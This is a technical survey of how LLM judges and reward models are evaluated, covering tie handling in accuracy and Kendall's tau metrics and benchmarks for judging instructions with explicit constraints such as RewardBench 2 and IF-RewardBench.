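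Directional accuracy gives no credit for a tie. If Q flipped a coin on its 18 unneeded ties, it would get about nine of them right and overtake P, with 61 of 80, even though coin flips use no information about the responses. Giving half credit for each of these ties produces the same expected score without the coin flips. Half credit suits best-of-N selection, where a developer has to pick one response even when two share the top score.

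A judge can raise its accuracy where both decide by tying on hard pairs. It could reach 100% by deciding one easy pair correctly and tying on the rest, so the figure means little without the share of pairs the judge decided (62 of 80 for Q). The two figures together are useful to a developer who passes the judge's ties to a person.

Three-way accuracy gives credit for recognising a tie, but it gives none for calling a tie when people preferred one response, just as it gives none for picking the wrong winner. It also depends heavily on how many ties the data contain. A judge that always calls a tie scores 20% here but would score 53% on a set where people tied 53% of the pairs.

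Mean absolute error codes a win for A as 1, a tie as 0 and a win for B as −1, then averages the distance between the judge's verdict and the label. The penalty is therefore 2 for choosing the wrong winner and 1 for confusing a tie with a win. Dadkhahi and colleagues used the same penalties in their calibrated voting rule. On pairs where people chose a winner, mean absolute error ranks judges exactly as half credit does. Unlike half credit, it also penalises a judge for naming a winner when people called the pair a tie.

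### Kendall's tau and ties

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have struggled with this choice for years. Their "metrics" are judges that score one translation at a time, and an annual contest at the Workshop on Machine Translation ranks them by how well their scores match people's. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes the four versions of Kendall's tau that the organisers used between 2010 and 2022, which differ mainly in how they treat ties. The number in a version's name is the year of the contest that introduced it. Deutsch and colleagues proposed τ-eq.

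| Version | Formula | Judge P | Judge Q | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-10 | (C − D − J) / (C + D + J) | 0.50 | 0.30 | Directional accuracy |
| τ-14 | (C − D) / (C + D + J) | 0.50 | 0.53 | Half credit |
| τ-13 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.50 | 0.68 | Accuracy where both decide |
| τ-eq | (C + T − D − H − J) / all pairs | 0.20 | 0.28 | Three-way accuracy |
| τ-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + J)) | 0.45 | 0.56 | None |

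Each of the first four measures equals twice the accuracy in the last column, minus one, so it has the same strengths and faults as that accuracy. Deutsch and colleagues prefer to report three-way accuracy itself because a percentage of pairs is easier to understand.

None of the older versions gives credit for a correctly predicted tie. In one example, people give six translations error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A metric that scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gets a perfect 1.0 from τ-10, τ-13 and τ-14, although it picks a winner in six pairs that people tied. Another metric matches every tie but swaps the last two translations, and gets only 0.78. Three-way accuracy gives the first metric 60% and the second 93%.

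The choice also changed the ranking of real metrics. Expert translators marked errors in the 2022 English–German data, and 53% of the pairs tied, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Metric-X, a trained metric with fine-grained scores, tied on 0.7% of pairs. MaTESe, which was trained to mark errors, tied on 71.9%, and GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4, tied on 69.6%.

τ-10 ranked MaTESe 16th and GEMBA 15th in a list of 18, because it counts a tie on a decided pair as an error. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its score from −0.46 to about 0.15. τ-b instead ranked GEMBA first and MaTESe second, with Metric-X fourth.

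MaTESe ranked high under τ-b partly because its average left out some sentences. The organisers computed τ-b separately for the translations of each source sentence and averaged the results. If a metric gives all translations of a sentence the same score, the formula divides by zero, so the organisers excluded that sentence. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296 and MaTESe scored 0.281. A metric could therefore raise its τ-b by giving all translations of a difficult sentence the same score. Deutsch and colleagues confirmed this by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few wide bands, which raised its τ-b considerably.

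### Turning small margins into ties

Three-way accuracy is also unfair to scalar reward models. Such a model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so it is marked wrong on almost every pair that people tied, even when its two scores are close. If Judge P is a scalar model, its 60% doesn't show that it can't recognise a tie.

Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration, which treats a pair as tied if the margin is no larger than a threshold, ε. To find the threshold, a program tries the size of every margin in the data and keeps the one that gives the highest three-way accuracy. Here is an example with five pairs, where a positive margin favours A:

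| Margin | Human label | Verdict with ε = 0 | Verdict with ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Tie | A (wrong) | Tie (right) |
| −0.2 | A | B (wrong) | Tie (wrong) |
| 0.3 | Tie | A (wrong) | Tie (right) |
| 0.9 | A | A (right) | A (right) |
| −1.4 | B | B (right) | B (right) |

Accuracy is 40% without a threshold, 60% with a threshold ε of 0.1 or 0.2, and 80% at 0.3. It falls to 60% at 0.9, where the fourth pair becomes a tie, and to 40% at 1.4, where every pair is a tie.

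With calibration, Metric-X rose to first place on the English–German data with 60.5%, while MaTESe came fourth with 58.2% and the GPT-4 version of GEMBA came sixth with 57.3%. Calling every pair a tie would score 53.4%, which makes these results less impressive. A calibrated judge can't score below that baseline, because a large enough threshold turns every pair into a tie.

When the developer chooses the threshold on the test data, as Deutsch and colleagues did, the method can raise a judge's score but never lower it. They defend this as a fair way to compare metrics, since each metric gets its own best threshold. But the score overstates how well a judge would recognise ties on new data, where nobody knows the best threshold.

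The size of the overstatement depends on how similar the new data are. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with BLEURT-20, a trained metric, by swapping thresholds between the 2021 and 2022 contests. For English–German, the best thresholds differed by 0.03, and using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by a relative 2%. For Chinese–English, the thresholds didn't transfer. People had tied 23% of the 2021 pairs and 41% of the 2022 pairs, and the best threshold for 2021 was so low that the metric almost never predicted a tie. A developer who wants to use the judge's ties should therefore choose the threshold on separate pairs with a similar share of ties, then score the judge on the test set.

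Using a single threshold also assumes that a given margin means the same thing everywhere on the scale. With Metric-X, tie calibration produced ties mainly between high-scoring translations, where people had often found no errors in either one. With COMET-22, another trained metric, tie calibration was better at finding tied pairs than at ranking pairs where people had preferred one translation. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting precision and recall separately for ties and winners, which would show this difference. Judge Q, for example, found 12 of the 20 human ties, a recall of 60%, but only 12 of its 30 ties were right, a precision of 40%.

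The threshold can also produce inconsistent ties. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3 and ε is 1, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. A developer can't use such verdicts to sort responses into groups of equal quality.

### Questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2 tests how a judge treats equally good answers without asking it to call a tie. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. Malik and colleagues wrote these prompts by hand with help from AI models. The score is a weighted combination of two parts:

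- The judge must score every correct answer above every incorrect one.
- The gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 6.0, "green" 3.5, "blue" 3.0 and "brown" 2.5. It satisfies the first requirement because "brown", the only wrong answer, comes last. It fails the second because the gap between "blue" and "brown" (0.5) is smaller than the gap between "red" and "blue" (3.0). Scores of 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0 would satisfy both requirements.

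This matters in reinforcement learning with GRPO. In the first case, the mean reward of the four answers is 3.75, so GRPO would make "green" and "blue" less probable even though both are correct, and the policy would learn to answer "red" every time. In the second case, the mean is 2.58, so all three correct answers would become more probable. The requirement compares two gaps from the same prompt, so it needs no threshold, and multiplying all the scores by ten would not change whether it is met.

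A high average score over the other five domains doesn't guarantee a high score on Ties. The table lists both scores for each judge.

| Judge | Type | Other five domains | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Trained, scalar | 84.7 | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Trained, scalar | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| LMUnit, Llama 70B | Trained, generative | 78.5 | 90.6 |
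| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 77.0 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 70B | Trained, scalar | 73.6 | 88.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork had the best overall score, but nine of the 20 judges listed below it scored higher on Ties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost ten points lower on Ties than on the other domains.

Larger reward models had higher Ties scores. When Malik and colleagues trained on both of their preference datasets, the Llama models scored 76.4 with 8 billion parameters and 88.3 with 70 billion, and the corresponding Tulu models scored 60.6 and 83.1. The effect of training data was less consistent. Their best Qwen 7B model scored 62.4 with GPT-4o's labels, 56.0 with Skywork's curated pairs and 87.6 with both, but the Tulu 8B model scored only about three points higher with both datasets than with the better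 one alone.

The subset is small, and its scores correlated less closely with best-of-N results than those of most other domains. This is expected because best-of-N only requires a correct answer to rank first, so large gaps among the remaining answers don't affect it. The subset also covers only ties between correct answers, so it doesn't test whether a judge recognises a tie between two equally bad responses or two with different strengths.

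### How often people tie

How a developer treats ties also affects how many human votes it takes to tell two models apart. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) counted ties in Chatbot Arena data for pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9%. Among closely matched models, where the better one won at most 60% of the decided votes, the median was 21.1%. Dropping ties therefore removes a larger share of votes from close comparisons than from easy ones.

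Tang and colleagues found much higher draw rates, which barely depended on how closely matched the models were. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", so the two analyses may have counted different votes as ties.

Lee then calculated how many votes it takes to detect a difference between two models with 90% probability. The number depends on a model's lead, the distance between its win rate and 50%. The table uses the 10th-percentile lead, which is smaller than the lead in nine out of ten model pairs.

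| Treatment of ties | Lead | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.133 | 186 |
| Give each model half a vote | 0.105 | 300 |
| Count them against one fixed model | 0.093 | 385 |

The ratios are more reliable than the numbers themselves. Lee's formula for a test at the usual 5% significance level, 2.63 divided by the square of the lead, gives 149, 239 and 304 votes. The paper's main table also has a smaller 10th-percentile lead of 0.082, which implies 395 votes.

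The increase from 186 to 300 overstates how many extra votes are needed when ties count as half votes, because the formula treats every vote as a full win or loss. Suppose a model wins 60% of decided votes and 20% of all votes are ties. If ties are dropped, the formula gives 263 decided votes, which means collecting about 329 in total. If ties count as half votes, the lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, and the formula gives 411. But half votes also reduce the variance from the 0.25 that the formula assumes to 0.20, and correcting for this brings the total back to 329.

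Ties increase the number of votes an evaluation needs because they favour neither model, but giving each side half a vote adds almost nothing to that increase. At the median tie rate of 11.4%, a developer has to collect about 13% more votes than the formula gives for decided votes alone. At a tie rate of 21.1%, the developer has to collect 27% more.

### Evaluations that drop the judge's own ties

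Pointwise judges often give tied scores because they use a coarse scale, so it matters a lot whether an evaluation drops ties. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative judge, the Thinking Reward Model. It writes a list of criteria for one image, checks the image against each and gives a score from 0 to 10. Their main results for image generation leave out every pair in which a pointwise judge gave both images the same score. An appendix also reports results with half credit for ties. The table compares the trained judge with its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, prompted to score one image at a time.

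| Benchmark and judge | Judge's ties | Accuracy, ties dropped | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-T2I: Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 40.9% | 58.9% | 54.6% |
| GenAI-T2I: Thinking Reward Model | 12.2% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| MMRB2-T2I: Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 56.6% | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| MMRB2-T2I: Thinking Reward Model | 20.7% | 67.9% | 63.9% |

Dropping ties understates the gain from training. On MMRB2-T2I, the trained judge leads the starting model by 8.5 points when ties are dropped and by 10.4 points when they get half credit. Whitehouse and colleagues counted ties as errors when they tested J1. Under that rule, the trained judge would score about 54% and the starting model about 26%.

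Dropping ties also makes the trained judge look better beside judges that must name a winner. Bai and colleagues list 65.8% on MMRB2-T2I for a prompted GPT-4.1. The trained judge scores higher than that with ties dropped (67.9%) but lower with half credit for ties (63.9%). If GPT-4.1 chose a winner in every pair, the half-credit comparison is fairer, and the claim that the trained judge surpasses GPT-4.1 on this benchmark doesn't hold. On GenAI-T2I, the trained judge is well ahead under either rule.

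Other benchmarks build half credit into the main score. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of research ideas and gives 0.5 for a tie. When a judge must find the best of four ideas and the best one ties for the top score, the judge gets one divided by the number of tied ideas. Malik and colleagues use the same rule when prompted models rate the responses in RewardBench 2 separately, because these models often give several responses the same rating. Under this rule, a judge that gives everything the same score gets the score expected from random guessing.

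Xin and colleagues do drop ties in a separate test of best-of-N selection. Their trained scalar judge and a prompted GPT-5.5 each chose the best of seven ideas for each of 60 topics, and two experts compared the choices. A topic counted as a tie if both judges chose the same idea or the experts found the two choices comparable. The trained judge won 63.3% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, but the lead was not statistically significant. The same percentage could come from 31 wins, 18 losses and 11 ties, or from 19 wins, 11 losses and 30 ties. Counting each tie as half a win would give 60.8% in the first case and 56.7% in the second.

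### What to report

A developer who tests a judge on data with ties should publish the five counts C, D, H, J and T, from which readers can calculate any of the scores for themselves. The report should also state:

- what annotators meant by a tie, and whether the labels include pairs of two bad responses
- whether the judge's ties are explicit verdicts, equal scores, small margins or conflicts between the two response orders
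- the threshold for a small margin, if there is one, and which data the developer used to choose it
- the score for calling every pair a tie, next to any three-way accuracy

The main score should match how the system will handle ties. Half credit fits a system that breaks ties at random. If a person will review the tied pairs, accuracy on pairs where both the judge and the human raters pick a winner is more informative, together with the share of pairs where the judge picks one. When "neither is better" is itself a useful answer, the developer should use three-way accuracy, or mean absolute error if naming the wrong winner does more harm than missing a tie.

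## Testing the judge on instructions with explicit constraints

Explicit constraints are a hard test for a judge because the response that breaks a rule may also be better written. Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, with a limit of 20 words, and the judge compares a 30-word answer with a 13-word one. If fuller explanations usually won in its training data, the judge will tend to favor the longer answer. To choose the shorter one, it has to identify the limit, count the words and give more weight to the limit than to the quality of the explanation.

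Preference data seldom trains a judge directly to check constraints. A label shows which response was preferred, but not whether the other one broke a constraint or was just dull. Even when the rejected response did break a constraint, it usually differs from the preferred one in other ways too, so a judge can pick the right response without checking the constraint. A good test therefore needs pairs in which one response follows the constraint, the other breaks it, and the two are otherwise similar.

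### Judges outside their training data

A judge given an instruction with an unusual constraint is working with material unlike its training pairs. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse trained judges perform on unfamiliar material in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, though they used questions with known answers instead of constraints.

They sorted nine models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, and the pairs from both groups covered the same problems.

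The researchers then trained judges from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B on judgments written by GPT-4o. They compared supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments, DPO, and a combination of the two losses. The table gives accuracy on questions outside the training data, averaged over the three base models. A pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both response orders, so guessing scores 25%.

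| Training method | Older training data, older responses | Older training data, newer responses | Newer training data, newer responses | Newer training data, older responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 35.1% | 31.6% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.5% | 43.5% | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| DPO | 54.8% | 51.4% | 56.6% | 54.4% |
| Both | 62.2% | 57.9% | 63.8% | 61.6% |

All nine judges trained on older models' responses did worse on responses from newer models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Their average loss was 3.6 points, but untrained models lost nearly as much, 3.5 points, so newer models' responses seem to be harder to judge with or without training. Singh and colleagues instead take the trained judges' losses as evidence that trained judges don't carry over to newer models.

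Retraining provides better evidence that judges become outdated. On the same newer responses, judges trained on newer data scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than those trained on older data. Supervised fine-tuning gained at most 2.0 points from the newer data, while the two methods that used DPO gained at least 4.0. The retrained judges also remained usable on older responses, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old judges.

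Updating an old judge worked less well than training a new one. Singh and colleagues gave their three older DPO judges one extra pass through the newer responses. The Llama judge's accuracy on newer responses rose from 33.9% to 37.2%, but a Llama judge trained on them from scratch reached 40.9%. The Ministral and Mistral judges changed by less than one point and stayed about four points behind the judges trained from scratch. Singh and colleagues conclude that continued training gives a more balanced judge. It did narrow the accuracy gap between old and new responses, but partly because the Ministral and Mistral judges got worse on the old ones.

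Unfamiliar questions reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar responses did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judge did worse on responses to new questions than on fresh responses to training questions, and the average drop was 4.9 points. The strongest judge, Mistral trained with both losses on newer responses, fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. The untrained models' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the two sets, so the new questions were not simply harder. The judges had probably learned something about the training questions, perhaps including their answers.

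The judges lost fewer points on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Their scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer responses and by 1.1 to 4.5 points on new questions. All these judges learned by imitating GPT-4o's reasoning. A judge that learns from its own verdicts through reinforcement learning, as J1 does, may lose more or fewer points.

### LLMBar and the IFEval pairs

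*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, an early test of whether judges check the instruction at all. It has 419 pairs, each with one objectively better response. The researchers took 100 pairs from existing preference data, then filtered and edited them until the better response was beyond dispute. For the other 319, the adversarial set, they created a worse response that departs from the instruction but often looks good on the surface. A judge that considers only polish will score below 50% on those pairs.

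Small prompted models still fall for this, but strong judges rarely do. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of judges on the adversarial set in *IF-RewardBench*. A prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.9%, worse than guessing. The trained 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 88.1%, and a prompted Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7%. Scores are now so high that LLMBar no longer separates the best judges.

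The IFEval part of Preference Proxy Evaluations is harder because its wrong responses contain mistakes that models made naturally. IFEval is a set of prompts with simple constraints that a program can check. Frick and colleagues had four models write 32 responses to each prompt they received, and a program marked each response right or wrong. They dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's responses were right, then drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong response from the same model. The two responses in a pair therefore share a style.

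Reward models from 2024 did poorly on these pairs. The nine that Frick and colleagues list scored 54% to 64%, and prompted models such as Claude 3.5 scored 56% to 58%. A rule based only on length scored 52%. The best reward model, InternLM2 with 7 billion parameters, scored 64%, and a 340-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored 63%, so size gave no clear advantage.

Program-checked constraints also test only a narrow part of instruction-following. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, warn that using them as rewards can teach a model to satisfy the rule at the expense of the main task. In their benchmark, a model writes a document from an outline, with constraints that apply only to certain sections. Some of these constraints need a judge because no program can check them. Models trained on a matching dataset sacrificed the main task to the constraints much less than models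 trained on the usual simple constraints. A high score on IFEval pairs shows that a judge can detect a broken rule, but not that it would notice a response that follows the rule and neglects the task.

### Several constraints at once

FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs of responses to instructions with up to five constraints. For example, one instruction asks for a one-sentence summary of a dialogue that is under 15 words and includes a given word. The better response is the one that meets all the constraints, so the choice should depend little on taste. The benchmark comes from *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which also introduced EvalPlanner. On this benchmark, EvalPlanner built on Llama 3.1 70B beat Skywork-Critic, a trained judge of the same size, by 13%.

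Whitehouse and colleagues later tested J1 on both FollowBenchEval and the IFEval pairs. Random guessing scores 25% on FollowBenchEval, which requires the right verdict with the two responses shown in either order, and 50% on the IFEval pairs, which use a single order.

| Judge | IFEval pairs | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 50.0% | 45.3% |
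| J1 8B | 54.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 62.3% | 52.2% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| J1 70B | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B, scalar | 66.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | – | 71.7% |

J1 70B gained 17.1 points on FollowBenchEval over the Llama model it started from, but only 5.0 on the IFEval pairs. For the 8-billion-parameter J1, the gains were 18.1 and 1.2 points. Part of the difference comes from FollowBenchEval's stricter scoring, under which a verdict that changes when the responses are swapped cannot count as correct. J1's training made its verdicts depend less on response order, so better constraint checking does not explain all of the gain on FollowBenchEval.

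The training data may also matter. Most of J1's constructed pairs contain a response to a slightly altered request, which is more like a response that ignores part of a long instruction than one that answers the right request in 23 words instead of 20. On the same benchmark's mathematics pairs, where J1 had trained on similar problems, the 70-billion-parameter judge gained 12.9 points, more than twice its gain on IFEval.

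FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs, so small differences in score mean little. J1 70B gets eight more pairs right than EvalPlanner 70B, and the prompted DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, gets five more right than J1 70B.

Extra votes didn't help J1 with the IFEval constraints either. Taking the most common of 32 verdicts raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's score from 86.0% to 88.1% on mathematics but left it at 67.2% on IFEval. The score of DeepSeek-GRM, another trained generative judge, rose from 59.8% to 70.4% with 32 samples, but it also used a second trained model to help select which samples to count.

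### One response that obeys and three that don't

The Precise Instruction Following domain of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each, such as answering without the letter "u". The judge has to rank one response that obeys the constraint above three that don't, so random guessing scores 25%.

All four responses come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. Malik and colleagues consider this necessary because if a dull response followed the constraint and an excellent one broke it, nobody could say in advance which should win. For the same reason, they removed constraints that ruin the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They also avoided mismatches, such as adding a constraint about variable names to a prompt that doesn't ask for code.

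The constraint domain was the hardest of the six for nearly every leading judge. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama had the best constraint score on the original leaderboard, 66.3%, compared with its 98.4% at spotting off-topic responses and 96.7% on safety. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9% on constraints and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. With 160 prompts, each constraint score has a margin of error of about seven points, so Skywork's lead over Gemini is uncertain.

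Malik and colleagues' own reward models did much worse. The best version for each combination of base model and training data scored between 31.9% and 45.0%. Larger base models didn't help. When trained on both preference datasets, the Llama version scored 44.4% at 8 billion parameters and 41.9% at 70 billion. Ordinary preference training evidently did little to help these models judge whether responses followed unusual rules, even where it made them good judges in other respects.

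Newer prompted models have since scored highest. When Wen and colleagues ran the same test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4%, GPT-5-mini 71.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 68.1%. Skywork scored 64.4% in their run, slightly below its original score.

### IF-RewardBench

Many real instructions are more complex than a single added rule. They can contain several requirements, refer to earlier messages or depend on a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). IF-RewardBench, released in March 2026, covers all three cases. Its 842 instructions have an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 393 of them stand alone, 202 belong to longer conversations and 247 involve a system prompt.

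Many of its constraints can't be checked reliably by a program, including some that concern style or social setting. Even to test whether each of ten titles is at most eight words long, a program must first identify the titles in the response. The researchers therefore wrote a checklist of constraints for each instruction, and annotators marked every response against every constraint. Where a source benchmark came with its own checking program, the researchers used that. Two people judged each response independently and agreed on 92% of their marks (kappa 0.67), and a third settled the disagreements.

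For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses. The researchers then had to turn the checklist marks into preferences without deciding which constraints matter most. They kept a pair only if one response did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Suppose an instruction asks for an explanation of the blue sky in at most 20 words, without the word "scatter", ending in a question:

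| Response | At most 20 words | No "scatter" | Ends in a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | No |
| Y | Yes | No | No |
| Z | No | No | Yes |

X beats Y because it meets every constraint that Y meets and one more. X and Z are not paired, even though X meets two constraints and Z only one, because a reader who cares most about the question might prefer Z. Y and Z are not paired either.

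Annotators then reviewed the remaining pairs and removed those in which both responses broke the same rule but the loser broke it less badly, and those in which the responses differed a lot in style or writing quality. Two annotators had to approve each pair, and 71.2% were kept, leaving 9,145. The winner is the longer response in 49.35% of them, so a judge that prefers longer responses gains no advantage.

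Each judge ranked the responses to an instruction, and Wen and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b to measure how well its ranking matched the human preferences. For a judge that never declares a tie, tau-b is twice the share of pairs it gets right, minus one.

Without a checklist, prompted models and trained generative judges compared the responses in pairs, while scalar models scored each response separately. In the checklist version, a prompted model marked each constraint as met or broken, and the response's score was the share of constraints it met.

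| Judge | Type | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted | – | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.6 | Prompted | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | 0.178 | 0.356 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Trained, scalar | 0.133 | – |
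| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 70B | Trained, scalar | 0.124 | – |
| RRM-32B | Trained, generative | 0.072 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| RM-R1 32B | Trained, generative | 0.052 | – |

Skywork's 0.133 was the best result for any trained judge and corresponds to about 57% of pairs judged correctly. Gemini 3 Flash's 0.513 corresponds to about 76%. LMUnit, which Wen and colleagues class as discriminative but the RewardBench 2 leaderboard classes as generative, reached 0.081. The figure for people comes from annotators who had no part in making the labels. They used the checklist, so the figure doesn't show how well people would do without one.

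Every prompted model in the table did better with the checklist, but even then most missed many violated constraints. Wen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. On violations, human annotators scored 0.74, Gemini 3 Pro 0.68, GLM-4.6 0.53 and Qwen3-32B 0.34. Scores on constraints that responses had met were much closer together, between 0.75 and 0.92 for every judge and the human annotators. Weak judges can score well on this second measure because responses met about three-quarters of the constraints. A judge that marked every constraint as met would score about 0.85, which is also what Qwen3-32B scored.

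Judges were best at checking numbers and formats and worst at checking constraints on style and social situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. Conditional instructions, which ask for different things in different cases, were harder than plain lists of requirements. Judges were also less accurate when instructions had more constraints and when stronger models had written the responses. Singh and colleagues likewise found that even untrained judges do worse on stronger models' responses.

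Written reasoning helped judges more when they used the checklist. Turning it off lowered GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.284 with the checklist, but only from 0.270 to 0.253 without it. Taking a majority vote over five runs raised its score to 0.484 with the checklist and 0.302 without it. Using more than seven votes did not raise scores further.

In some instructions, the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. Under the benchmark's rules the system prompt takes priority, but most judges preferred the response that obeyed the user. On the instructions where such conflicts are common, only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini did better than chance. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 and Skywork −0.489. A judge with a strongly negative score can tell the responses apart but applies the opposite priority, which a clearer judging prompt might partly correct.

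### One judge, two very different results

Skywork was the best reward model on RewardBench 2's constraint test but scored close to chance on IF-RewardBench. Wen and colleagues ran the same judges on several benchmarks, so differences in set-up between laboratories can't explain the discrepancy. IFBench, in the third column, has 444 pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

| Judge | LLMBar, adversarial | RewardBench 2, constraints | IFBench | IF-RewardBench, no checklist |
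|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 88.7% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 88.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% | 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6, prompted | 86.8% | 51.3% | 61.7% | 0.270 |
| Skywork Llama 8B, trained | 88.1% | 64.4% | 62.8% | 0.133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 43.9% | 33.1% | 57.7% | 0.000 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 70B, trained | 81.5% | 38.8% | 59.9% | 0.124 |
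| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 83.1% | 38.1% | 62.4% | 0.054 |

The contrast between the benchmarks is partly, but not entirely, due to their different measures. A judge that puts the response that follows the instructions in first place for 64.4% of RewardBench 2 prompts gets between 64% and 88% of the individual pairs right, depending on how many of the three bad responses it ranks above that one when it fails. That is still more than the roughly 57% on IF-RewardBench. A difference in scale also can't explain why the order of the judges changes. Skywork beats GLM-4.6 by 13 points on RewardBench 2 but scores half as high as GLM-4.6 on IF-RewardBench.

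Both benchmarks take all responses to a prompt from one model, so this choice doesn't explain the conflict either. It may help explain why LLMBar is so much easier. LLMBar's bad responses were made to depart from the instruction, while the bad responses in the later tests are ordinary attempts by the same model that wrote the good ones.

The kind of constraint is a more likely cause. RewardBench 2 adds one rule that a program can check, and one response follows it while the other three break it. In IF-RewardBench, two responses may match on four constraints and differ only on a fifth, perhaps tone. A scalar model has to express that small difference in a number that also reflects everything else about the response. Longer conversations and system prompts add to the difficulty but aren't the main problem, since Skywork scored only 0.153 on the single-turn instructions. Instructions with conflicting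 system prompts are too small a part of the benchmark to explain the low average, and leaving them out would raise Skywork's average from 0.133 to only about 0.18.

How researchers filtered the pairs may also matter. Malik and colleagues checked that following the rule hadn't made a response worse in other respects, but the response that followed it could still be better overall than the others. Wen and colleagues also removed pairs whose responses differed a lot in writing quality. A reward model that is good at recognising quality but poor at checking rules would therefore benefit less from that strength on IF-RewardBench than on RewardBench 2. Nobody has tested this, though an easy test would be to have annotators rate the RewardBench 2 responses with the constraint hidden.

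Skywork's training data is another possible explanation. Its 26 million pairs come from public sources and may include constraints like those in RewardBench 2, though probably not the same prompts, since the benchmark's were unpublished. Skywork's earlier Llama 8B model, trained on far less data, scored only 42.5%, which fits this explanation. But the new recipe gave just 50.0% with Qwen3 8B as the base, so overlap would have to help one base model much more than another. Searching the training data for similar constraints would help test this.

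Wen and colleagues conclude that dedicated reward models generalise poorly, because strong general models clearly beat them. But the models they compare differ in age and size as well as in judge training. Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the Llama models on which the trained scalar judges were built, and it is probably far larger than Skywork, which has 8 billion parameters. It is fairer to compare each trained judge with a prompted model of the same family and size. Skywork scores 0.133, and the prompted Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.000. Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge scores 0.124, compared with 0.054 for Llama 3.3 70B, a slightly newer relative of its base model. Judge training therefore seems to have helped a little with constraints, and most of the gap to Gemini probably comes from the underlying model.

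The trained generative judges RRM-32B and RM-R1 32B score 0.072 and 0.052, lower than the 0.178 of QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size prompted to act as a judge. The trained judges may have learned to compare responses in ways that suit mathematics and chat better than lists of requirements. Wen and colleagues didn't test J1, so it's unclear whether its good results on FollowBenchEval would carry over.

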